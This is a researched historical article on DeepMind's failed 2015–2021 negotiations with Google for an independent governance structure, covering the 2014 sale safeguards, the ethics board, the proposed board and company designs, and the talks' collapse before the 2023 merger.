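# DeepMind's failed bid for independence from Google and the case its leaders made for the 2023 merger

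## DeepMind, Google and the terms of the 2014 sale

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. From 2015 to 2021 the founders negotiated with Google for a legal structure that would keep very powerful AI out of one company's sole control. One plan was a board split evenly between DeepMind, Google's parent company and independent members. Google ended the talks without agreeing. In April 2023 it merged the laboratory with its other AI research team, Google Brain, under the name Google DeepMind. The laboratory's leaders presented the merger, and the Gemini models that followed, as the way to develop AI that benefits everyone.

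When those talks began, the founders already held a set of promises from the 2014 sale. The negotiations were largely an attempt to replace them with something firmer.

### The founding aim

DeepMind's goal from the beginning was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hal Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, that the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In a message that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis reminded his staff that in 2010 many people thought of general AI as science fiction, decades away.

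Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander already preoccupied with AGI. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's school days. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis was the laboratory's chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

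Safety was part of the project early on, partly because of the people the founders knew. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, describes their ties to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher at the centre of a community that feared machines cleverer than people might turn on their makers. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the investor who put in £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Over lunch at the rocket company SpaceX in 2012, its owner, Elon Musk, told Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

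The founders had different fears about AI. Suleyman told a London audience in 2015 that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" (Mizroch, 2015, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Wall Street Journal). He worried about lost jobs, disinformation and public anger. Hassabis imagined the best researchers avoiding a race by working as a single team, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. If only one laboratory is going to build AGI, who owns that laboratory matters a great deal. Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, and he believed that independence was the best guard against the technology becoming dangerous.

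### Why the founders sold

The price of talent changed his mind, according to Metz and colleagues. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose work had just shown how well neural networks could recognise objects, auctioned himself and two students to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. A start-up with a few million pounds from investors could not match such bids, and by then Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

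Raising money was also getting harder. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012, Hassabis resented the time he spent raising funds, and Google's credible promise of enough computing power persuaded him to sell. Hodson says Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by making games. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can have enough money to carry on but far too little to stop richer rivals hiring its staff or to run the experiments it wants.

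Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, but he would not accept their safety conditions. Hassabis also concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop Google's purchase. In an hour-long call, Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, should not control the future of AI. The LessWrong reviewer rightly points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later paid for this kind of work as independent companies, so it was possible, if hard. Both, however, took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon or Google to do it.

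Hassabis spent much of 2013 working on the terms of the sale. He expected to get Google's cash and computing power while keeping DeepMind a separate entity in London with its own research agenda. Reports of the price differ, though the exact figure doesn't matter to the later dispute. Mizroch put it at about $400 million, Hodson at $600 million, and Metz and colleagues at $650 million.

### The safeguards

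According to Metz and colleagues, the founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology. Google accepted both conditions.

The exact scope of the military promise is uncertain. Mizroch, writing about a year and a half after the sale, described a ban on military or intelligence use. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, quotes Hassabis in the 2026 essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The interviewer in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* put it as "military or weapons purposes". The difference matters because a ban on intelligence work would cover a good deal of surveillance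 that a ban on weapons would not. The only account from Google's side is vaguer. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* relates that Alan Eustace, a senior Google executive at the time, has indicated that Hassabis accepted the purchase on the understanding that the company would take an ethical approach to AI. The sale promise is separate from the AI principles that Google announced publicly in 2018. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported that Google removed the ban on military use from those principles in 2025.

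Google never disclosed much about the ethics board. In 2015 Suleyman would not tell Mizroch who sat on it, how Google chose them or what powers they had, and promised only that the company would make this information public "in due course". When asked why the board was secret, he said he had made the same point to Page. Google had been more open a year earlier, when it set up a panel on Europe's "right to be forgotten" with named members and public meetings.

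In 2019, Hodson reported that there was a contract behind the board. A person familiar with the transaction told him that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created would rest with a panel called the Ethics Board. A second source told Hodson that all three founders had seats on it. If this is accurate, Google accepted very unusual terms for a buyer, paying several hundred million dollars for a company whose most valuable future product it could not freely direct.

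Neither company has published the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. Most of the important legal details are therefore unknown, including how the agreement defines AGI, who decides that DeepMind has built it, how large the board is and who appoints it, whether the founders could outvote Google's members, and what a court could order if Google ignored a decision. Hodson's source thought the legal backing was solid, and it may have been. But the sale made Google the sole shareholder of DeepMind. A sole shareholder can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and the two parties to a contract can normally agree to rewrite it. Unless the agreement also gave rights to somebody outside the group, such as the founders personally, Google may have been able to rewrite it on its own.

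Even on the most generous reading, the terms had a second weakness. Hodson describes the board's control as applying to AGI, which did not exist. It is unclear whether the board had any say over the systems DeepMind was building in the meantime, or over what Google did with them.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. *Ego, Fear and Money* (ABS News Service, 2023), a fuller reprint of the New York Times history, describes the meeting. Page came with his co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to human survival, also attended. DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman gave a talk titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming",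 warning that the public would blame Google for lost jobs and that the company would have to share its wealth. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

The board never met again. Musk, Isaacson writes, dismissed the whole thing as worthless. (Isaacson's chronology seems to put the meeting before May 2015; Metz and colleagues give an exact date and spoke to three people who knew about the meeting, so theirs is the safer one.)

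The board's membership was a deeper problem than the disagreement about jobs, which would not have ended the board by itself. Musk had tried to block the sale, and before the end of 2015 he had helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google, with Hoffman among its backers. The *Book review* quotes a passage by Mallaby in which Hassabis was angry that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans under a pretence of good faith and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Whatever Musk learned that day, DeepMind had found out that the outsiders who knew enough about AI to oversee it might also want to build it.

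That left DeepMind with a promise of independent oversight but no working board to provide it, while its research was speeding up. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about ten years sooner than most researchers had expected. The group that met at SpaceX may not have been the Ethics Board of the Review Agreement. Hodson referred to the Ethics Board in 2019 as a body that still existed, four years after the only meeting anyone has described. Either there was one board, which had stopped meeting, or there was a second board whose work nobody outside has seen.

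### Alphabet and Google Brain

Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced that a new holding company, Alphabet, would own Google and a number of smaller companies working on long-term ventures. Page became head of Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over Google. Alphabet called the smaller companies its bets, and each had its own chief executive and was separate from Google's main business. DeepMind's founders could now point to a model of separation that their owner had designed.

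Alphabet still owned its bets, and they needed its money. Hodson writes that loss-making subsidiaries drew the attention of Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer. Google Fiber, an internet provider, was put on hold once it became clear that a return would take decades. AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services.

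Google also had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which was led by Jeff Dean and was working on neural networks before Google bought DeepMind. Google bid in Hinton's auction partly to strengthen Brain. Brain remained a team within Google's research division until 2023, while DeepMind had its own offices, leadership and mission. This arrangement gave DeepMind freedom, but it probably also weakened its bargaining position, because Google never depended on DeepMind alone for its AI research.

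### Where the inside story comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the relationship comes from three journalists, each of whom saw only part of it. Hodson spoke to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors, most of them anonymously. Hassabis declined repeated requests for an interview. Hodson's article is the main source for the Review Agreement, but its account of the agreement's legal strength, the most important point, rests on one unnamed person. He wrote it before the negotiations had ended.

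Parmy Olson broke that news in May 2021, in the report behind The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Her sources knew about the founders' plans and about the video call on which, as Fudzilla retells it, Hassabis told staff that the effort was over. Her report left open what had become of the original ethics board, as The Verge noted in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind told The Verge that it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years, which is mildly worded but confirms on the record that discussions took place.

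Mallaby had by far the best access. For *The Infinity Machine* he talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also with rivals, mentors, business partners and an estranged cofounder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The Council employs Mallaby, so its praise for the book counts for little. The LessWrong reviewer, who has no such tie, found it carefully researched apart from some small errors, but thin on why DeepMind turned Musk down. Fortune (2026) reported that Mallaby and Hassabis appeared on stage together in London after publication. Mallaby is most useful on what Hassabis thought and wanted, and especially credible where he reports something that embarrasses Hassabis. His chief witness, though, was a senior Google executive explaining years afterwards why he had stayed. That doesn't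 make the book unreliable, but its account of Google's motives needs support from elsewhere. Agreement between Hodson, Olson and Mallaby is useful evidence, but weaker than three separate confirmations, because some of the many anonymous sources may have talked to more than one of them.

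## The legal structures proposed for an independent DeepMind

After the sale, DeepMind was an ordinary British company with a single shareholder. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, its entry in the official Companies House register, lists among the directors an attorney with an address at Google in New York, appointed on 24 January 2014. The directors describe their aim as the company's long-term success in DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, but a sole shareholder largely decides what counts as success.

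DeepMind's founders worked on three plans for making it independent. Under one, DeepMind would have become a separate company within Alphabet, one of its "bets", with a nine-seat board divided equally between DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members (the 3-3-3 board). Under another, the founders would have left Google and started again as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders, using $5 billion that outside backers had pledged. Under the third, Google would have taken over DeepMind's applied work, and the research side would have become what the founders called a global interest company. Google would have paid this company $15 billion over ten years and received a licence to its technology.

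Mallaby's book is the main source for the 3-3-3 board and the outside pledges. Olson (2025) describes the split plan in detail in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, and Suleyman described it briefly on the record to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2023. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published a draft of any of the plans, so some answers in the table are inferred from the type of company and marked "presumably".

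| | Alphabet-company plan | Walk-away plan | Split plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | DeepMind and Alphabet fill three seats each. Who picks the three independents is unclear. | Presumably the company's members. Who they would be is unclear. | The founders and Alphabet take three seats each, beside three independents. Who picks the independents and the six separate trustees is unclear. |
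| Who pays? | Alphabet, plus whatever DeepMind earns | Outside backers, with $5 billion in pledges | Google, with $15 billion over ten years |
| Who owns the technology? | Presumably DeepMind, and through it Alphabet, subject to the 2014 safeguards | Presumably Google keeps the existing work and the new company owns what it builds | Presumably the research company, with a licence to Alphabet |
| Who employs the staff? | Presumably DeepMind | Presumably the new company, if they agree to move | Google for applied staff, presumably the research company for the rest |
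| What happens in a dispute? | The board votes. What follows if Alphabet ignores the vote is unclear. | Presumably the courts decide | DeepMind's leaders had no clear answer, according to Olson |

### The 3-3-3 board

Olson writes that Google suggested the Alphabet-company plan, under which DeepMind would have reported its own profits and losses. Her book also describes a nine-seat board, but as part of the split plan. In her account, the members would have been Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for DeepMind, Page, Brin and Pichai for Alphabet, and three independent commercial directors, and they would have made decisions by majority vote. The founders may have carried the same board over from one plan to the next.

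Suppose DeepMind wants to keep a new system out of Google's products, and each side votes as a bloc. A majority of the nine directors is five. DeepMind and Alphabet have three votes each, so each needs two of the three independents to win. If two independents side with DeepMind and one with Alphabet, the system stays out by five votes to four. Unlike an owner that can overrule its subsidiary at any time, Alphabet would have to persuade two people who did not work for it.

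This balance is easy to upset. If one founder leaves and nobody fills the seat, the board has eight directors and a majority is still five. DeepMind then has two votes and must win over all three independents, while Alphabet still needs only two of them. Suleyman did leave DeepMind, in 2019. If a founder stays but votes with Alphabet, Alphabet needs just one independent. According to Olson, the founders disagreed about how to control a dangerous AI. Hassabis thought the world's best mathematicians might be able to do it, while Suleyman thought this put too much faith in numbers and theory and wanted people to govern it. Alphabet's side may not have been united either, since Hodson counted Page as a sympathiser of DeepMind.

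A lot therefore depends on who chooses the independents, how long they serve and who can dismiss them. If Alphabet could pick two independents who reliably agreed with it, it would already have its five votes. As the owner, Alphabet could also still replace directors, so the founders would have needed a further agreement that Alphabet could not cancel alone to protect the seats.

Even a secure majority on the board would not have controlled DeepMind's funding. DeepMind's income and loss in 2017 imply total costs of about £336 million. The income, all of it from other Alphabet companies, would have covered roughly two months of that year's work. If the board had voted five to four against letting Google sell a system to an army, Alphabet could have obeyed but halved the next year's budget, or moved DeepMind's experiments to the back of the queue for Google's computers. Neither response would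 have broken the board's decision. The directors would have known this before they voted, and some might reasonably have allowed the sale to avoid losing half the budget.

The founders could have guarded against this by getting several years of funding in advance, or a contract for a fixed amount of computing power with a right to buy the rest elsewhere. Without a protection like these, the 3-3-3 board would have had the most power over matters that Alphabet didn't care much about.

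### A company without shareholders

The walk-away plan would have removed Alphabet from the board and the ownership. British law allows this through the company limited by guarantee, a form that clubs, charities and other nonprofits commonly use. *Types of company*, a section of the Companies Act 2006, distinguishes it from the other kind of limited company, the company limited by shares. If a company limited by shares fails, its shareholders can lose only what they paid, or still owe, for their shares. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Under another section of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), each member promises to contribute up to a certain amount if the company closes with debts. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives £1 as an example.

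According to Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee*, the members of such a company control it much as shareholders would, but have nothing to sell. Nobody could therefore have bought the new company the way Google bought DeepMind. A hostile buyer would have had to win over the members.

Companies limited by guarantee usually cannot pay dividends, because their own rules prohibit it. Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* explains that no law forbids these companies to distribute profits, though restrictions are common. According to ACCA's guidance, the articles, which are the company's constitution, will generally list specific objectives and prohibit the distribution of any surplus.

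The list of objectives matters more than the ban on dividends. Directors of an ordinary British company must promote its success for the benefit of its members. Where a company has other purposes, section 172 of the Companies Act instead gives directors a duty to achieve those purposes. If the new company's articles put safety first, a director who rushed out an unsafe system to make money could have breached that duty. At DeepMind as it stood, a director who delayed a profitable system on safety grounds might have had to explain how the delay benefited Google.

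In general, only the company or its members, not the public, can sue a director for breaching this duty. Members can also change most of the articles with three quarters of the votes. The choice of members was therefore the most important decision in the design, but the least is known about it. If the three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, had been the only members, the company would have been independent of Google but accountable only to them.

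A company limited by guarantee cannot issue shares, so it cannot sell a stake to investors. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory with expensive staff and machines. The company can borrow, but lenders want interest and repayment, and a laboratory that expects to lose money for years is a poor borrower. The backers who pledged $5 billion could not have bought ordinary equity in the company. They would have had to give the money away, lend it, or invest in a subsidiary that had shares. Which of these they had in mind matters a great deal, because an investor in a profit-making subsidiary will eventually press for profits.

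Staff pay raises the same difficulty. Technology companies attract researchers partly by paying them in stock, which a company without shares cannot do. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, according to Hodson, who also put Hassabis's stock from the sale at around £100 million. The new company could have paid high salaries and cash bonuses, but it could not have offered researchers a stake in its future value, as OpenAI and Anthropic later could. Some people would have joined for the mission anyway, and the founders would have been betting that there were enough of them.

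A US public benefit corporation avoids much of this. It has shareholders, but its directors must weigh their financial interests against a stated public benefit. It can sell shares and pay staff with them. Suleyman's next company, Inflection AI, took this form, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), and Wiblin put the investment in it at over a billion dollars. Axios reported that Jeff Dean chose the same form in 2026 for a new venture, Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor and supplier of computing. However, shareholders elect the board. If Google had held most of the shares in such a company, it could have replaced directors who it thought gave the public benefit too much weight.

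The Review Agreement limited Google's power but did not give the founders the right to take DeepMind's intellectual property with them. They could have resigned, and many researchers might have followed, but the code, patents and trained systems belonged to a company that Google owned. The new laboratory would have started with people, money and what those people remembered, and it might have faced a lawsuit over how much of that knowledge they could use.

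### The global interest company

The split plan was meant to give DeepMind the independence of the walk-away plan while Google continued funding it. According to Olson, DeepMind's leaders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to prepare the split plan, and consulted a leading specialist in commercial disputes.

British law has no category called a global interest company. Suleyman told Wiblin that it was a company limited by guarantee, with a charter that set out an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI. It would have had a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, and the ability to spend "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social work. The mission in the charter and the absence of shareholders who could demand profits ahead of it would probably have been bigger changes than the duty to consider stakeholders. Directors of ordinary British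 companies already have to take employees, customers and the community into account, and DeepMind's own directors report each year on how they do it.

Olson's account differs from Suleyman's on ownership. She writes that Alphabet would have kept part of DeepMind, and that the founders told their staff Google would hold some of the shares in the new nonprofit. But a company limited by guarantee has no shares. At least two arrangements would fit both accounts. Google might have been a member, with votes but no stake it could sell. Or a company limited by guarantee might have controlled an ordinary company in which Google held shares, much as OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The founders may also have been describing a plan whose details they had not settled. These versions would have given Google very different amounts of power, and the public record does not show which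 one the lawyers were drafting.

A second board of six fully independent trustees was to sit beside the nine-seat operating board and keep the company to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would have published their names and decisions. This was a large step after the secrecy around the first ethics board, because a trustee could have objected in public. Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that DeepMind had approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and that some of the candidates had agreed to serve. Her book adds a former CIA director to the list. Retired statesmen were unlikely to found a rival laboratory, as Musk had done. But they would have relied heavily on DeepMind's own staff to tell them what its systems could do, and they might not have used their position well.

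It is unclear what the trustees could have done beyond objecting. They might have had a veto over the operating board, or only a right to publish their opinion. The six trustees could also have split three to three, and someone would have needed to decide what happened in a tie.

The technology licence was at least as important as the boards. Olson describes it as an exclusive licence to the AI advances DeepMind made to improve Google's search services. An exclusive licence normally shuts out everyone else, sometimes including the owner. If this one covered only some tools for Google's search engine, DeepMind could have done as it liked with everything else. But Olson also writes more generally of an exclusive licence between the two companies. If that meant all commercial uses, only Google could have made money from DeepMind's technology, even though DeepMind would have owned it. The wider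 the licence, the less DeepMind could have earned from other customers, and the more it would have depended on the $15 billion.

A licence is also the natural place for a ban on weapons, because the owner of a technology can forbid some uses and sue a user who breaks the terms. A separate company could have sued Google, which a subsidiary can hardly do to its parent. According to Olson, Suleyman wanted the rules to bind Google legally, but neither he nor the other leaders could explain how this would work. Nobody had a clear answer to whether DeepMind could sue if Google later chose to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

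Part of the trouble was vague wording. Managers asked staff to draft guidelines against using the technology for human rights abuses or "bad purposes," but nobody could say exactly what those purposes were. A court can enforce a ban on guiding missiles much more easily than a ban on doing bad things. DeepMind also had few people to do the drafting. Olson reports that fewer than a dozen of its nearly 1,000 employees worked on ethics in 2020. The guidelines are the weakest part of the split plan as Olson describes it, because the founders had thought hard about who would sit on the boards but much less about what the boards would enforce.

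### Who would have paid

Google's promised $15 billion averages $1.5 billion a year, more than three times DeepMind's total costs in 2017. It is unclear whether that would have kept pace with the price of computing power. According to Olson's source, the money was a grant that DeepMind could use while operating independently, set out in a term sheet that Pichai signed. A term sheet outlines a planned contract. This one was not legally binding, so DeepMind could not have sued for the money.

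Olson's account does not make clear whether DeepMind would have received the $15 billion upfront or in yearly instalments. The timing would have mattered nearly as much as the total. DeepMind could have defied Google for years if it had all the money at the start. If Google could delay the instalments or attach conditions to them, DeepMind would have had the same problem as with the 3-3-3 board, where it could win a vote and then lose its budget.

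DeepMind's leaders also wanted the laboratory to earn its own money. Suleyman built a division called Applied to look for practical uses in health care, energy and robotics, and another team improved YouTube's recommendations and the targeting of Google's advertisements. A source familiar with the agreements told Olson that Google had promised DeepMind half the money these improvements brought in. Given the size of Google's advertising business, that could have been a large sum, but the two companies would have had to agree on how much of any rise in revenue was due to DeepMind, and Google would have kept the accounts. They had reason to expect disputes. DeepMind said in 2016 that its algorithms had cut the energy bill for cooling Google's data centres by 40 per cent, but some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated, since Google had used algorithms for this long before it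 bought DeepMind.

In health care, DeepMind could sell to customers outside Alphabet. Its Streams app was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and hospitals would have paid a fee that depended on its performance. By the end of 2017, Suleyman had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. But the work depended on access to patients' records, and the British information commissioner found that one of the partner hospitals had handled them unlawfully. This made health care an awkward source of income for a company asking the world to trust it with AGI. The split plan would also have sent such applied work to Google, so the research company would probably have lost its hospital income just as it became independent.

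The most surprising source of income was the stock market. According to Mallaby, Hassabis set up a secret team of about 20 researchers to build AI systems for trading. A successful trading business would have needed no customers or hospital records, and its profits would not have depended on Google's advertising. But to cover DeepMind's 2017 costs from trading alone, a fund earning 20 per cent a year would have needed about £1.7 billion, and somebody would have had to provide that money and risk losing it. Unless the outside backers did so, the obvious lender was Google.

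## How the negotiations ran from 2015 to 2021 and why they failed

Google itself proposed separating DeepMind from the company. After the Alphabet reorganisation of 2015, Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, and Verily, which works in the life sciences, became separate businesses. Olson told the podcast Keen On America in 2024 that DeepMind's founders heard they could do the same. Mallaby, whose book is the source for most of the dates up to 2018, also writes that Google suggested the spin-out. DeepMind's internal name for the talks that followed was Project Mario.

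The offer probably came from Page, who had little to lose by it. He ran Alphabet, which would own DeepMind whether or not the laboratory was part of Google, and Olson says that he trusted Hassabis and had "a very special bond" with him. Pichai, however, had just taken charge of Google, and a spin-out would have taken a famous AI laboratory away from it.

### From the first term sheet to Aviemore

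The two sides had a term sheet by 2016, but Pichai objected that November. People who knew about the effort say that Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, also opposed a separate DeepMind. She and other executives argued that AI was too important to Google's strategy to let DeepMind separate, and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google itself, whereas Waymo could expect many.

The point about customers was fair, but it had been just as true when Google made the offer. Since then, DeepMind had come to seem more valuable. AlphaGo won its match in Seoul in March 2016, with an audience that Hodson puts at 280 million people. The win was probably the best argument DeepMind ever had for running its own affairs, but it also gave Google a very good reason to keep the laboratory.

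The founders began to look for a way to leave Google without relying on its money. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind independent, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby. Hoffman was an odd choice because he was also a backer of OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival. He had invested in it after attending the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX, which Hassabis regarded as a betrayal. That Hassabis turned to him anyway suggests that very few people both had a billion dollars to spare and took AGI seriously.

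More meetings followed in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where researchers and technology executives had gathered to discuss how to make AI beneficial. In June, DeepMind flew its staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them it would become a separate organisation. The staff loved the plan, Olson says. Ten days later, Google produced a heavily amended draft of the agreement.

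So the founders had announced a deal they did not yet have. They may have thought that Google would find it harder to refuse once hundreds of researchers expected independence. But the founders had made the promise, and Google had told the researchers nothing. If the talks failed, Hassabis would have to face the same people and take the promise back. From then on, the founders probably found it easier to keep negotiating, however slowly, than to admit that the talks were going badly.

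However, some people at Google evidently still wanted an agreement, though on different terms. Google could have simply refused, but it paid lawyers to rewrite the draft.

### The agreement of 2018

The negotiations came closest to succeeding in 2018, when Alphabet's board heard a presentation of the plan and Google signed a term sheet. This was probably the term sheet Olson describes, which promised DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, since she also says Google signed after the Scottish trip.

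In Mallaby's account, the agreement collapsed after John Giannandrea, who ran Google's search and AI work, left for Apple in April 2018. The split plan had reached Alphabet's board, but it was so intricate that it needed senior people inside the company who were willing to make it work. The term sheet was not legally binding, so the remaining executives were free to drop it.

The founders also asked Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, for support, and he turned them down. His refusal mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because the Google deal was now in trouble and the founders had no alternative without outside help.

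Olson dates Google's reversal much later. In the version she gave Keen On America, Google agreed to the plan, DeepMind's founders "waited for it to happen", and Google changed its mind during the Covid pandemic. Both versions could be true. The deal may have ended in practice in 2018, when the people who had to carry it out lost interest, and formally only in 2020 or 2021, when somebody at Google told Hassabis. Axios, following Mallaby, says that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, which would fit a serious effort from about 2016 to 2019 better than one that continued until 2021. If so, many of DeepMind's staff spent two years or more waiting for independence after it had become unlikely.

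### Google takes the health team

In November 2018 DeepMind's staff saw how Google could use its power as owner. According to Hodson, Google announced a new health division, and five days later news came that it would absorb DeepMind Health, Suleyman's team, which made the Streams app. The team's partner hospitals got three days' notice. The takeover seemed to break Suleyman's written promise in 2016 that patients' data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not mean Google could use the data in other products. It also said that everyone had agreed on the merger. According to people close to the team, many of its members were angry and more of them planned to leave.

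DeepMind Health had its own oversight body, a panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the kind of powers that a company's non-executive directors have, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise DeepMind in public.

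Huppert had a point, because public criticism can embarrass a company into behaving better, but it could not keep the health team out of Google. If Bracken's version is right, Suleyman refused to give real powers to the panel overseeing his own division while asking Google to accept binding limits on DeepMind's most important technology. Google's executives could reasonably have wondered whether the founders wanted independent oversight or simply to be in charge.

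### Suleyman and Page leave

Suleyman left DeepMind the following year. Olson, who investigated the matter for The Wall Street Journal, told Keen On America that staff had alleged bullying, that DeepMind hired an outside lawyer to look into the allegations, and that Suleyman lost his management role and went on leave. He then became a vice-president at Google. At the time, DeepMind disputed reports that it had put him on leave and called the break a mutual decision after "10 hectic years", according to a Verge story reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation. At the end of 2019 he announced that he would work at Google with Jeff Dean, by then its head of AI, and Kent Walker, its chief legal officer.

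Some people took Suleyman's move as fallout from the quarrel between DeepMind and Google. Olson's account suggests the cause was his conduct as a manager. If so, the move is poor evidence about the talks. It still hurt DeepMind's position, because Suleyman had been the founder most interested in governance. Hoffman did not lose faith in him, and in *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a note on Suleyman's later move to the investment firm Greylock, praised him for caring deeply about the ethics and governance of AI.

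Page stepped down as head of Alphabet in the same month, December 2019, and Pichai took over while continuing to run Google. Pichai had objected to the spin-out in 2016, and he now ran both the company that would lose DeepMind and the company that would have to approve its departure.

### The end of the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to win a more independent structure was over. Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the following month. She later said she did not know which Google executive had told Hassabis, though she assumed it was Pichai. She described Google's message as "we're going to draw you in even tighter" and said most people at DeepMind were very disappointed.

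The Journal's story mentioned two of the founders' ideas, a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarised the Journal's report, giving up control made no financial sense to Google because it had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses.

DeepMind's losses are a better reason for Google to have refused the split than the purchase price, which Google had spent seven years earlier and could not get back by keeping DeepMind. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* gives the loss for 2019 as £477 million, or about $660 million. Under the split plan, at $1.5 billion a year, Google would have paid more than twice as much to license some of DeepMind's work as it was paying to own all of it. DeepMind's costs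 were rising quickly, so the gap would have narrowed, but the exchange still seems hard to justify financially.

Money was not necessarily the real reason. Alphabet could easily afford either sum, and Google had known roughly what DeepMind cost when it signed the term sheet. It was also easier to give a laboratory full of idealists a financial objection than to say that Google wanted to control AI itself. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) guessed that control was the motive, and noted that Pichai had publicly called AI the key to Google's future.

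After the talks failed, a DeepMind spokesperson said that the company "could not be prouder" of its progress and had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The claim of operational autonomy was largely true in 2021, as DeepMind still had its own leaders, offices and research programme. But it had this autonomy because Google allowed it, and the founders had spent six years trying to change that.

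### The Advanced Technology Review Council

Hassabis also told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee their work. Olson identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google said that Suleyman already sat on it, and DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. Suleyman worked for Google by then, so Ibrahim was the only publicly named DeepMind representative on the council.

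Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the council as a rotating committee of senior executives from the product, research and business sides of the company. It was the top level of a three-level system. Specialists within the product teams dealt with ordinary questions, review committees handled harder ones, and the council took the most difficult cases and those likely to set a precedent. It also made policies that applied to several parts of Google.

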